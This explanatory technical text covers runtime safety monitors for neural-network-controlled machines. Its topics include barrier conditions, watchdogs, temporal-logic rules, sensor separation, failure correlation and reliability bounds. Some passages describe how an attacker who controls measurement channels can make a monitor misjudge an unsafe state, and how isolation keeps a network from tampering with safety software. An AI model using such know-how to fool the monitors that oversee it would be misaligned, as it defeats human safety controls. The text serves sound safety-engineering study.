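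A real vehicle needs time to slow down, so h must also take account of the braking distance. For a vehicle whose brakes can provide a deceleration a, engineers can use

h = d − 0.5 − v²/(2a)

If h is not negative, the vehicle can still stop at least half a metre from the wall. Under full braking, the distance to the wall and the braking distance shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant. Every state in the safe set is therefore recoverable, as in Simplex.

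If the controller requests acceleration u, then dh/dt = −v(1 + u/a), and the barrier condition becomes u ≤ a(αh/v − 1). The table gives this limit for a vehicle travelling at 2 m/s, with a = 2 m/s² and α again 1 per second.

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 m | 2.5 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| 2.5 m | 1.0 m | −1 m/s² (half braking) |
| 1.5 m | 0 m | −2 m/s² (full braking) |

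The monitor passes on the permitted command closest to the one the controller requested, so it can intervene gradually, whereas a Simplex monitor replaces the whole controller at once. If the controller is simple and fixed, engineers can also check its safety in advance. *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) does this by examining only the boundary of the safe set and showing that h does not decrease there.

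*Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) describes a test of a barrier condition on a full-size truck without a trailer. The condition comes from ordinary driving advice to stay at least half as many metres behind the vehicle in front as the speedometer shows in kilometres per hour, so at 90 km/h the gap must be at least 45 metres. With the gap z in metres and the speed v in metres per second, the condition is h ≥ 0, where h = z − 1.8v. The truck's cruise controller violated it when running alone, but not when the monitor could adjust its commands.

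A barrier condition depends on an accurate physical model. On a wet floor, the brakes of the vehicle in the table might provide 1 m/s² instead of 2. Its braking distance from 2 metres per second would then be 2 metres instead of 1, and the monitor would overestimate h by a metre. The distance d must also come from a reliable source. If the warehouse monitor took d from the neural network's map, it would miss the pallet that the network had marked as floor, and h could stay large until the collision. Even with perfect measurements, the monitor detects only violations of the limit it was given, so it would not react to a vehicle heading for the wrong shelf.

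### Timing checks

A timing check measures how long it has been since a component last showed that it was working. The usual device is a watchdog timer, which triggers a fixed response unless the program resets it before a deadline. The hardware can be very simple. In *FATAL+* (2012), an oscillator advances a counter, a register holds the time limit, and a small circuit called a latch records that the limit has passed.

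A heartbeat works similarly between separate components. One sends a short message at regular intervals, and the other raises an alarm if the messages stop.

Suppose the network in the warehouse vehicle delivers a new map every 100 milliseconds, and each map resets a watchdog with a limit of 250 milliseconds. One slow map will not cause a false alarm. If the computer loses power, the watchdog raises the alarm between 150 and 250 milliseconds later, depending on when the last map arrived. At 2 metres per second, the vehicle travels at most half a metre in that time. With a shorter limit, the watchdog would detect the failure sooner but stop the vehicle more often for harmless delays.

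The response to a failure depends on how disruptive a restart is and whether the machine can wait for one. *Development of On Board Computer for a Nanosatellite* (2019) proposes several layers of protection for a small satellite, because restarting the whole computer is disruptive. A software watchdog first stops only the process that has failed to report. If the software watchdog stops resetting the hardware timer, a separate power board switches the computer off and on again. *TALOS (Total Automation of LabVIEW Operations for Science)* (2024), a control system for scientific experiments, tries to restart a frozen program before halting operations. In its safe mode, everything stays idle until a person intervenes.

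*Flexible Development of Dependability Services* (2019) sets stricter requirements for automation in electricity substations. If the system can't recover in time, the watchdog must disconnect it from the plant, set its outputs to predefined safe values and alert the operator. The watchdog must also keep working when the system restarts.

The component that checks for heartbeats can also crash, so in the hospital software described in *A Pathophysiological Model-Driven Communication for Dynamic Distributed Medical Best Practice Guidance Systems* (2016), supervising and supervised components send heartbeats to each other.

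Timing checks detect crashes, lost power and frozen programs very reliably, but they don't check whether an output is correct. The map that shows the glossy pallet as floor still arrives on time and resets the watchdog. A badly designed heartbeat can continue after the useful work has stopped if a separate part of the program sends it, or if the camera freezes and the network keeps processing the same image. Engineers can reduce this risk by resetting the watchdog only when the network has finished processing an image with a new time stamp.

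### Rules over sequences of events

Sometimes every reading is acceptable on its own but the sequence is not. Temporal logic is a notation for rules about such sequences. The operator G means "always", and F[a,b] means "at some point between a and b seconds from now". Signal temporal logic applies these operators to continuous measurements such as distance and speed. A rule for the warehouse vehicle could be

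G(d < 3 → F[0,1] (v < 0.5))

Whenever the nearest object is less than 3 metres away, the speed must fall below 0.5 metres per second within one second. The table applies this rule to two seconds of driving, with readings every half second.

| Time | Distance d | Speed v | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 4.0 m | 2.0 m/s | No requirement yet |
| 0.5 s | 3.0 m | 2.0 m/s | No requirement yet |
| 1.0 s | 2.0 m | 2.0 m/s | Speed must fall below 0.5 m/s by 2.0 s |
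| 1.5 s | 1.1 m | 1.6 m/s | Deadline not yet reached |
| 2.0 s | 0.5 m | 0.8 m/s | Violation |

The vehicle brakes, but too weakly. Signal temporal logic also measures the size of the violation. The vehicle's lowest speed before the deadline was 0.3 metres per second above the limit, so the rule's margin, called its robustness, is −0.3. The monitor needs very little memory to compute this, but it can't report the violation until the deadline passes, when the object is only half a metre away. A barrier condition would have required stronger braking sooner.

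*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tested a monitor of this kind on a neural network that detects pedestrians. In its framework, FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment), engineers write requirements in fixed sentence patterns, such as "if C holds, then R must hold within a certain time". Software then translates each requirement into temporal logic and generates a monitoring program from it.

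The test used one rule. Any object the network classifies as a pedestrian within a 30-metre cone ahead of the car must have a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames while it stays in the cone. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the processor time the network needed, and less than a megabyte of memory.

Yang and Wang tested the network in a driving simulator on 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones. They made the difficult scenarios harder with rain, fog, low sun and street furniture that partly hid the pedestrians, rather than altering the network's output to create failures. The network failed to meet the requirement in 31 of the difficult scenarios without reporting any error. The monitor detected 29 of these failures, or 93.5%. It raised no false alarms in the ordinary scenarios.

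In one scenario the rule detected, a mailbox hid up to 40% of a pedestrian, and the network's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. In another, the car turned into low sun and the network lost a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor raised an alarm because that pedestrian, which it had been tracking, disappeared without leaving the cone. The rule counts both failures as critical violations, though only the second is clearly dangerous. The first may be harmless, since the network never lost the pedestrian.

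In the two failures that the monitor missed, the network confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule covers only objects that the network classifies as pedestrians, so it did not apply. Yang and Wang suggest a further rule that a true pedestrian must never receive the label "statue". However, a monitor could check this only with another way to identify pedestrians. A simulator provides that information, but a car on the road would need a second system that recognises pedestrians.

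The 93.5% figure also needs some caution because Yang and Wang counted failures by checking the network's output against the same requirement that the monitor enforces. The result therefore mainly shows that the monitor detects violations of its own rule, and is weak evidence of how many dangerous perception errors it would catch in general. The sample is also small. With 29 detections out of 31, the true rate could be as low as about 79% at the 95% confidence level. They reported false alarms only for the ordinary scenarios, although rain and glare are more likely to cause them.

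The monitor also depends on the network for its labels and confidence scores. If the network never detects a pedestrian, the rule has nothing to apply to. The glossy pallet causes this kind of failure because the network marks it as floor from the first image. A temporal rule that uses the scanner's distances, like the one in the table, could still detect the danger.

### Why simple checks rarely judge a decision

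The four mechanisms can detect that an object is present, a quantity has crossed a limit, an output is late, or an expected event did not follow. They can seldom identify the object. Ferreira and colleagues illustrate this with an emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle. Simple laser distance measurements can't distinguish the two. A monitor that stopped the car for every object would be safe in one sense, but it would make the car of little use.

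For such requirements, Ferreira and colleagues recommend monitoring the learned component's inputs, internal activations or outputs. Many of the methods they review also contain learned parts. They report that the experimental results conflict, and that some methods did well in the original papers but poorly in later tests. They therefore still consider traditional monitors indispensable for the conditions that simple sensors can check.

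Checking whether a decision was sensible is harder still. Bansal and colleagues describe a deer that jumps in front of a car. If the network misses the deer, Perception Simplex applies the brakes, which prevents the collision or at least reduces its speed. Once the network detects the deer, the monitor releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the animal. Hitting the deer may be the best option if swerving would cause a worse crash with another vehicle. But the monitor would also release the brakes if the driving software had chosen badly.

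To distinguish these cases, the monitor would have to predict what would happen if the car braked, swerved or continued, and compare the results. That is a large part of the driving task, which engineers gave to a learned system because they could not write simple rules for it.

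## Does the monitor need its own sensors?

A monitor needs its own sensors if it has to catch failures of the primary system's sensors. If the only danger is a neural network misreading good data, simpler software can check the same data, as Perception Simplex does with laser readings. But a blinded laser sensor would mislead both the network and that monitor. When a single cause disables both the primary system and its monitor, it is called a *common-cause failure*. Separating the two further removes some of these shared causes but always leaves others.

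### Degrees of separation

A monitor for the warehouse vehicle could get its data in at least five ways. The table lists them from the least to the most separate.

| What the monitor uses | A fault it can detect | A fault that still disables both sides |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own map of the floor | A pallet disappears from the map between two images | The network never marks the pallet as an obstacle |
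| Images from the same camera, with simpler software | The network misreads a clear image | Mud covers the lens |
| A second camera on the vehicle | Mud covers one lens | The lights in the warehouse go out |
| A laser scanner on the vehicle | The lights go out | A knock tilts the front of the vehicle, so both sensors point over the pallet |
| Cameras or scanners on the ceiling | A knock tilts the vehicle's sensors | Smoke fills the warehouse |

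Yang and Wang's pedestrian monitor belongs in the first row because it depends on the network's labels and confidence scores. Perception Simplex belongs in the second row and uses a laser instead of a camera.

Using sensors that rely on different physics helps because a condition that defeats one kind often doesn't affect another. For example, a laser sensor supplies its own light, so it works in the dark. However, a single object can defeat both kinds, as very shiny wrapping might.

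More separation can also add faults. A ceiling camera has to send its warnings to the vehicle, usually by radio, and the vehicle needs a rule for what to do when the radio link fails.

### Shared power, clocks and calibration

Separate sensors can still fail together if they depend on the same equipment. For example, if the camera and the scanner draw power from one converter, both stop working when it fails. Engineers can make this particular fault harmless by using brakes that a spring applies and an electric current holds open, so that losing power stops the vehicle.

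A shared clock can cause a less obvious failure. Suppose the network and the monitor both discard old readings by comparing each time stamp with the computer's clock. If the clock freezes, both will still treat an image of an empty aisle as new five seconds later.

Shared calibration data can also cause the same error in both programs. Both need to know how far each sensor sits behind the front of the vehicle. If they take this from one file, and a technician enters a vehicle length that is 30 centimetres too short, both will overestimate the gap to every obstacle by 30 centimetres.

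### Isolating the safety software

The monitor's program also needs protection from the neural network's software, which is large, takes varying amounts of time to run, and often has an internet connection. Two separate computers would provide this, but they weigh more, take up more space and use more power than one. Nesti and colleagues instead ran both programs on one chip in the pendulum and rover described earlier.

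A hypervisor, a small program that runs directly on the hardware, divided it into two virtual computers. One ran the neural network under Linux. The other read the safety sensors, ran the monitor and the fallback, and sent commands to the motors. For the pendulum, the second had one of the four processor cores and 256 megabytes of memory.

The hypervisor gives each side its own cores, memory and ports. It also reserves part of the cache and memory bandwidth for each, so a busy network can't slow the monitor down. On the rover, the sides exchange data through two one-way buffers. The network's side can read the laser distances but can't alter them, and it can write only to the buffer that carries its proposed commands. In 10,000 trials, more than 99% of round trips between the two sides took 10 microseconds or less.

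To simulate an attack, the researchers let an outside user double the speed that the rover's network requested. The monitor reduced the speed near the walls, and the rover finished its course without a safety stop. This tested the speed limits more than the isolation, because nobody tried to break out of the network's virtual computer or overload the chip. Nesti and colleagues disclose that three of the seven researchers have ties to the company that makes the hypervisor.

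Both sides still share the chip, its power supply, the hypervisor and the rover's laser, so a failure in any of these could stop both. Nesti and colleagues do not study sensor faults, but they recommend a separate check for them.

### Can the monitor use the network's output?

Complete separation makes a monitor cautious. Perception Simplex has no lane information, so it may brake for a parked vehicle in the next lane if the network missed that vehicle. The network can usually locate the lanes, but according to Bansal and colleagues, safety standards for cars and aircraft prohibit safety software from using such unverifiable output. In *Synergistic Simplex*, they try to prove that some of this output is admissible.

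They represent the driving software as a graph. Each function, such as lane detection or planning, is a point, and an arrow from one function to another means the second depends on the first. A fault passes along an arrow with some probability. The arrows never form a loop, and every path ends at the function that produces the driving command.

The monitor checks one function, obstacle detection. The researchers sort the others by their position relative to it:

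- An independent function has no path of arrows to or from obstacle detection. Their example is lane detection.
- An upstream function feeds into obstacle detection, such as software that prepares the sensor data.
- A downstream function depends on obstacle detection, such as route planning. They exclude these functions because using them could create a loop, which their method can't handle.

The proof for independent functions is short. Suppose the network misses a parked car but detects the lanes correctly. The monitor finds the car with its own software and places it in the correct lane, so the monitor brakes. The probability that the missed car leads to a wrong driving command is zero, as in Perception Simplex.

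The two designs differ when lane detection and obstacle detection are both wrong. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault leads directly to a wrong command, f₂ the probability that the missed obstacle does so if nothing intervenes, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the monitor. The last column uses invented values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4.

| Design | Probability of a wrong command when both functions fail | Example |
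|---|---|---|
| No monitor | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.55 |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.28 |

Using lane information therefore reduces protection in this case. Bansal and colleagues accept this because neither design guarantees safety when lane detection is wrong.

For upstream functions, they prove the opposite. Suppose the software that prepares the laser data deletes a parked car's points, so the network misses the car. A monitor that processes the raw data still finds the car and brakes. If the monitor used the prepared data, the car would be missing from its data too. The probability of a wrong command would then rise from zero to the probability that the fault misleads the monitor times the probability that the missed obstacle leads to a wrong command. The guarantee would hold only if one of these two probabilities were zero.

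Information can also go from the monitor to the network. When the monitor rejects a command, it can send the planning software the positions of the obstacles it found and request a new command. The monitor checks the new command the same way and brakes if that one fails too. Sending this information can't weaken the guarantee, because no command reaches the car without passing the check.

### The simulation experiments

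Bansal and colleagues tested the use of lane information in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car's primary system was TransFuser++, a neural network that turns camera and laser data into driving commands. To simulate a missed obstacle, the researchers recorded its commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present.

The monitor brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything farther away. In one experiment the obstacle was in the car's lane, and in the other it was in an adjacent lane, close to the car's path. Each design had ten runs per experiment.

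| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane | Average time of completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Monitor with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

No car hit the obstacle in the next lane. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, neither monitored design completed the route, because the researchers ended each run once the car stopped.

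The lane information clearly reduced unnecessary stops in this scenario. It didn't make the car noticeably faster, though the time for Perception Simplex comes from a single run.

TransFuser++ can't accept obstacle positions from a monitor, so the researchers tested that link separately in another simulator, nuPlan, with different planning software. With an obstacle in its lane, the car completed 29 of 39 runs (74%). The researchers compare this with the CARLA runs, where no monitored car finished. But the planning software also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the link. They haven't tested both links together.

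### Are the lane and obstacle outputs independent in practice?

In the proof, two functions count as independent if neither depends on the other, even if both depend on a third. Lane detection and obstacle detection in TransFuser++ use the same camera and laser data, and both are outputs of one end-to-end network, which the developers trained as a whole to turn sensor data into driving commands. Such networks usually compute several outputs from the same internal layers.

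With those shared layers added to the graph, one path runs from them to obstacle detection, and another runs through lane detection to the monitor. A fault in the shared layers can therefore affect both the network's list of obstacles and the monitor. Paths like these make upstream functions inadmissible.

For example, suppose low sun blinds the camera, and the network misses a parked car and draws the lane boundary a metre too far to one side. The monitor uses the laser to find the car, but the wrong boundary makes it place the car in the next lane, so it only releases the accelerator, whereas Perception Simplex would have braked.

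The theorem remains true because it covers only cases in which the detected lanes are correct. Bansal and colleagues defend this condition by comparing lane detection to the brakes, which every such design also assumes will work. A car with faulty lane detection could drift into oncoming traffic whatever the monitor does. The defence is reasonable for lasting faults but weaker for brief ones. A lane boundary that is wrong for half a second may be harmless by itself, but it could cancel braking that the car needs at that moment.

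The experiments can't settle the question, because the researchers assumed the lanes were correct and introduced only one kind of error, missed obstacles. A better test would compare how often the lane output is wrong when the network misses an obstacle and when it doesn't. If the rates were similar, using the lane output would reduce safety only slightly.

The design also continues to assume that no sensor fails, although the monitor and the network both use laser data. If the laser loses part of its view, the camera may still show the network an obstacle there, but if the network misses the obstacle, the monitor can't catch the mistake.

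The assumption that obstacles are static matters more with lane information, because a vehicle in the next lane can move into the car's path. Perception Simplex might already be braking for a nearby vehicle that the network had missed, while the newer monitor would only have released the accelerator.

### When an attacker controls some of the measurements

Some monitors have to work with data that may be false. Suppose one sensor measures a gap of 1 metre to the pallet, another measures 4 metres, and either could be wrong. The monitor can't work out which is right from these two readings alone. If there are three sensors and at most one is wrong, the two that agree are right. In general, if up to q sensors may be wrong, a monitor needs 2q + 1 sensors measuring the same quantity to be sure of the true value.

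*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) extends this rule to systems whose sensors measure different things. Its example is a mobile phone network in which a learned controller balances the load between cells, the areas that each base station serves. A monitor hands control to a simple fallback if a cell nears overload. Much of the monitor's data comes from phones, which an attacker can easily buy and manipulate.

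The condition is that whichever 2q measurement channels are removed, the rest, observed over time, still determine the quantity the safety limit applies to. If this holds, the monitor can always work out whether to switch, even if an attacker controls q channels. Otherwise, the attacker can produce measurements that fit both a safe state and an unsafe one.

Let x be the state of the system, A the matrix that describes how the state changes in one step, Cx the sensor readings, and Hx the quantity that must stay within the limit. If two possible states differ by z, their readings after k steps differ by CAᵏz. If this difference is zero on all but 2q channels at every step, the condition requires Hz = 0, so states that produce the same readings on the remaining channels must be equally safe.

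The number is 2q because the attacker only has to change half of the channels that show the danger. Those q channels then fit a safe state. The other q still show the danger, but the monitor can't tell which half is false.

Al-Eryani simulated a ring of six cells with eight measurement channels. Six channels came from phones, and the other two were counters inside base stations that phones couldn't falsify. By the condition above, this system could tolerate one corrupted channel. With two corrupted, the attack pushed the load to 53 times the safe limit, but the monitor's estimate fell below a tenth of the limit and the monitor never switched.

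That monitor had to pick one of the states that fit the measurements, and the simulation let the attacker choose which. A more cautious monitor switches if any of those states is too close to the limit. Against the same attack, it kept the load below 60% of the limit. However, an attacker can make this monitor switch at any time, so the attack interrupts the service instead of making it unsafe.

Trusted sensors changed the result much more. With a third counter, the trusted counters could determine every cell's load by themselves, so the system could tolerate false data from all six phone channels at once. Trusted sensors don't have to outnumber the others if they are sufficient on their own. The same is true of the warehouse scanner, which measures the distance to the pallet directly, so it doesn't matter how many cameras are wrong.

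The safety limit also affects how many sensors the monitor needs. The original system could tolerate three corrupted channels when the limit applied to the total load, but only one when it applied to each cell, because checking the total requires less information.

A monitor that only compares the reports of the components it watches has no trusted channel. Al-Eryani tested one that scored five software agents by how well their reports agreed. During the attack, every agent reasoned correctly from false data, so no score fell below 0.48, even as the load went far past the limit. When an agent simply gave a wrong report, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02 and the monitor easily caught it.

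These results come from a simplified linear model, and the exact condition applies only when measurements have no noise. Engineers who estimate the model from data can also overestimate its tolerance. In one test, an error of about 0.14% in the estimated model raised the calculated tolerance from one corrupted channel to three. Al-Eryani therefore recommends a minimum margin, so that differences too small to measure don't count.

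The attack is also a worst case, because it assumes the attacker knows the system exactly. When the attacker's model was wrong by 1%, the attack left detectable traces in 92% of trials. Ordinary sensor faults are even less likely to produce readings that match a safe state so precisely. A monitor that only has to handle accidents may therefore need fewer sensors than the condition requires.

### Sensors outside the machine

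Sensors mounted in a building can cover areas that a vehicle's own sensors cannot. NVIDIA calls this outside-in safety. Its Halos Outside-In Safety Blueprint uses cameras around a facility to see past walls, loads and other vehicles. In an example from NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, the system controls the safety function of a forklift loading a trailer, based on whether people are in or near the trailer.

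These cameras are well separated from the forklift's own sensors because they don't share its lenses, mountings or battery. But the system uses learned AI software to find people in the images, and that software can also fail without warning.

The system therefore has a second monitor for its cameras. According to NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)*, this monitor reads the same video streams as the AI software. During installation, it records what each camera's images normally look like, including their brightness, contrast, sharpness and colour. Afterwards, it reports a camera as invalid if the images differ too much from this baseline, something covers the lens, or the video stream breaks up.

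The camera monitor is only partly independent because it runs different software but uses the same view of the scene. It can detect fog on a lens, but not a person whom the AI software misses in a clear image, because the person doesn't make the image look abnormal. It could also miss an old recording of an empty trailer, since the recording could match the baseline.

The baseline is fitted to data, so the monitor still has learned parts, but a normal range for brightness is much easier to check than a neural network. If a lens is already dirty when the camera is installed, the dirt may become part of the baseline. NVIDIA tells users to record a new baseline whenever a camera's mounting or scene changes.

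NVIDIA describes version 1.3 of the system as early access, with some features not ready for production. According to NVIDIA's *Known Limitations*, the trailer example is validated for only one forklift. If several enter the area, the system may not reliably match its commands to the right one.

### The costs of separate sensors

A separate sensor needs mounting, wiring and computing. On the rover, Nesti and colleagues had to divide the ports between the two sides and give the safety software half of the processor cores. They had to revise the assignment several times, and the division made testing and debugging harder.

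Separate sensors also need calibration. If a sensor points one degree to the side, it misplaces an object 10 metres away by about 17 centimetres. Timing errors have a similar effect. If two sensors on a vehicle moving at 2 metres per second take measurements a tenth of a second apart, their distances to the same pallet will differ by 20 centimetres. NVIDIA's *Safety Core Guide* requires synchronised video streams when two cameras work together.

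Even well-calibrated sensors sometimes disagree, so engineers must decide in advance what the system does when that happens. If either sensor can stop the vehicle, one false reading can cause an unnecessary stop, but if both must agree, the vehicle won't stop for a hazard that one of them misses. The warehouse scanner can stop the vehicle alone, so the system doesn't have to determine which sensor is right, and the operator accepts some unnecessary stops. An aircraft that can't simply stop may need a third measurement to settle the disagreement.

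NVIDIA's system combines reports from several cameras and accounts for which ones its camera monitor has flagged as invalid. This keeps a fogged camera from contributing misleading data, but if no other camera covers the same area, the system can't detect whether someone is standing there. The cautious response is to treat that area as occupied until the camera works again.

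## How much does an independent monitor lower the risk?

Suppose the warehouse network misses one in every hundred pallets in the vehicle's path, and the scanner also misses one in a hundred. The vehicle will hit one pallet in 10,000, the product of these rates, only if the failures are statistically independent, meaning that the scanner is no more likely to miss a pallet when the network has missed it.

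The scanner is often more likely to miss a pallet that the network has missed. Suppose 2% of pallets have very shiny wrapping, and the network and the scanner each miss half of those and none of the others. Each then misses 1% of all pallets. But about a quarter of the shiny ones get past both, so the vehicle hits 0.5% of all pallets, or one in 200. That is 50 times the 0.01% you get by multiplying the two miss rates.

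Safety engineers call an occasion when protection has to work a *demand*. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that some demands are harder than others, so if one device fails, the demand is more likely to be a hard one and the other device is more likely to fail too. The probability that both fail is the product of their failure rates plus the covariance of the two difficulties, which measures how much the same demands tend to be hard for both devices. In the pallet example, the product is 0.0001 and the covariance is 0.0049. Engineers rarely know the covariance of a real system and can't easily estimate it.

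### Programs written separately share mistakes

The best-known test of independence, from 1986, concerns N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification and the system follows the majority. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same program, which used radar echoes to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students did not discuss the program with each other.

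Each program had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers used a different set for each program, so that no single test could filter out a fault that several programs shared. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Two or more actually failed together in 1,255 cases, including two cases in which eight programs failed at once.

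Some pairs of programs failed on the same inputs far more often than these totals suggest. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed on 936. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one, but the Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs where the Virginia program failed.

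The students had made similar mistakes on the difficult parts of the problem. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson stress that their result shows N-version programming to be less reliable than the theory predicts, not useless. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which answers supporters of the method, describes the experiment as a test of one hypothesis, that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification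 of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. It combined 23 language models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 test cases. In the million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Using tools from different companies helped little. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different coding tools, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

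Redundancy still helped when Ron and colleagues let every possible group of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per group. However, one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the first average, and two sound programs can always outvote it. Voting can't remove a fault that two of the three programs share.

A monitor that repeats the primary system's task can fail on the same inputs. If a second neural network checks the warehouse images, its developers may well have trouble with the same pallets as the first network's developers, even if they work for another company.

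### A product that is valid

Littlewood and Rushby found a different pair of numbers that engineers can multiply. Their work began with Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it was free of faults. That claim was at least conceivable for the backup, which was hard-wired and much simpler.

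They therefore described the two systems differently. For the primary system they used pA, the probability that it fails on a randomly chosen demand. For the monitor they used pB, the probability that it is not *perfect*, where a perfect monitor never fails on any demand. There are then three cases:

- The primary system handles the demand, so no harm occurs.
- The primary system fails and the monitor is perfect, so the monitor prevents the harm.
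- The primary system fails and the monitor is imperfect. The monitor may still work, but Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails whenever the primary system does.

Only the third case can lead to harm, which gives the bound

P(system fails) ≤ P(primary fails and monitor is imperfect) = pA × pB

The last step can treat the two events as independent because whether the scanner is perfect doesn't depend on the particular demand. Its design either contains a fault that would make it miss some pallet or it doesn't, and this was settled when the engineers finished the design. A shiny pallet makes the network more likely to fail, and may make an imperfect scanner more likely to fail, but it can't make a perfect scanner imperfect. The worst-case assumption already covers the possibility that an imperfect scanner fails on exactly the same pallets as the network.

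If pA and pB are both 0.01, the bound is 0.0001, or one failure in 10,000 demands. The mistaken calculation gives the same number, but here it reflects a 99% chance that the scanner is perfect and the vehicle never hits a pallet, and a 1% chance that the scanner is imperfect and the vehicle may hit up to one pallet in a hundred.

Suppose all the vehicles in a company's fleet use the same scanner design and meet 10,000 pallets in their paths. The expected number of collisions is at most one, but most likely there will be none, with a 1% chance of up to about a hundred. Buying more vehicles with the same scanner doesn't spread this risk.

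### What counts as a perfect monitor

A monitor is perfect here if it never violates a stated safety property, however long it operates. For the warehouse scanner, the property could be that the brakes receive a stop signal within a tenth of a second whenever a solid object of a certain size enters the zone. The scanner could still count as perfect if its display were faulty or it wrote nonsense to its log.

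Engineers can support the claim that a monitor will never fail with a simple design, a mathematical proof that the program satisfies the required property, and tests without any failures. For such a monitor, Littlewood and Rushby consider it credible that pB, the probability that the claim is false, is between 0.01 and 0.0001. A single failure in the final tests disproves the claim, and Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the entire monitor.

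A learned monitor can hardly support the claim, because its developers usually report an error rate and so know that it makes errors. The robot monitor of Liu and colleagues missed about one failure in five. The probability that it is imperfect, pB, is therefore 1, and the bound is simply pA, the same as with no monitor. Even if a learned monitor had passed every test, engineers would have no written rule to compare with the safety property.

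A learned monitor can still be useful, but engineers have to measure how many of the primary system's failures it catches rather than multiply the two systems' failure probabilities. The same is true of a monitor without learned parts that is known to miss some demands.

### Allowing for doubt

Nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and a reason to doubt the estimate of one may also be a reason to doubt the estimate of the other. For example, if the network fails more often than expected in tests, an assessor may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the task, in which case the scanner's rule might be wrong too.

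Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a third number, C, the probability that some shared cause defeats both sides. If they assume that everything fails when such a cause exists, the bound becomes approximately

C + pA × pB

They suggest 0.00001 as a cautious value for C in a well-designed system. With pA and pB at 0.01, the total is then 0.00011, so C hardly matters. But if the engineers lower both to 0.0001, their product falls to 0.00000001 while the total stays just above 0.00001. From that point, better estimates of pA and pB barely reduce the total, and only having fewer shared causes would help.

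Littlewood and Povyakalo later avoided the assumption that the doubts are independent with the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 0.01 and 90% confident that pB is below 0.01. The doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 0.0001, the product of the two bounds.

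Perfection is also difficult to establish through tests. A long record without failures may mean that the monitor is perfect, or that it fails extremely rarely. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, report that in the worst case even infinitely many successful tests don't increase confidence in perfection. They therefore propose a weaker claim. A monitor is *quasi-perfect* if its probability of failure on a demand is below some very small number ε. If pB is now the probability that the monitor isn't quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

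ε(1 − pB) + pA × pB

The first term covers the rare failures of a quasi-perfect monitor. Zhao and colleagues choose ε so that such a monitor would probably never fail in its working life. A reactor protection system might face about 100 demands in 50 years, so an ε of 0.0001 gives a 99% chance of no failures. If pA and pB are both 0.01, the bound is about 0.0002, twice the original value. If a fleet of warehouse vehicles meets 100,000 pallets in its lifetime, the same 99% chance requires an ε of about 0.0000001, which adds almost nothing to the bound.

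A learned monitor could in principle be quasi-perfect. But without a proof, almost all the evidence would have to come from tests, and demonstrating such a low failure rate takes an enormous number of them.

### Broken hardware and wrong rules

A monitor with a perfect design can still break. Littlewood and Rushby leave random hardware faults out of their model because engineers understand them better than design faults and usually expect them to be rarer, but they note that adding them is easy. Suppose the scanner has a probability h of being broken when a pallet appears, for reasons unrelated to the network. The monitor then fails only if it is imperfect or broken, so the bound becomes pA × (pB + h). If h is 0.01, the example's bound doubles to 0.0002. A fault in equipment that the network and scanner share, such as a power supply, belongs in C instead, where pA doesn't reduce it.

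A wrong specification raises the risk more. The bound covers only violations of the stated property, so pA must count only those violations. Suppose the network fails dangerously on 1% of demands, and in 40% of those failures the obstacle is an overhanging load that the scanner's flat zone can't reach. The bound applies to the other 60%, which contribute 0.006 × 0.01, or 0.00006. The overhanging loads contribute 0.004 however well the engineers built the scanner. The total is about 0.0041, so the monitor removes 59% of the risk instead of 99%.

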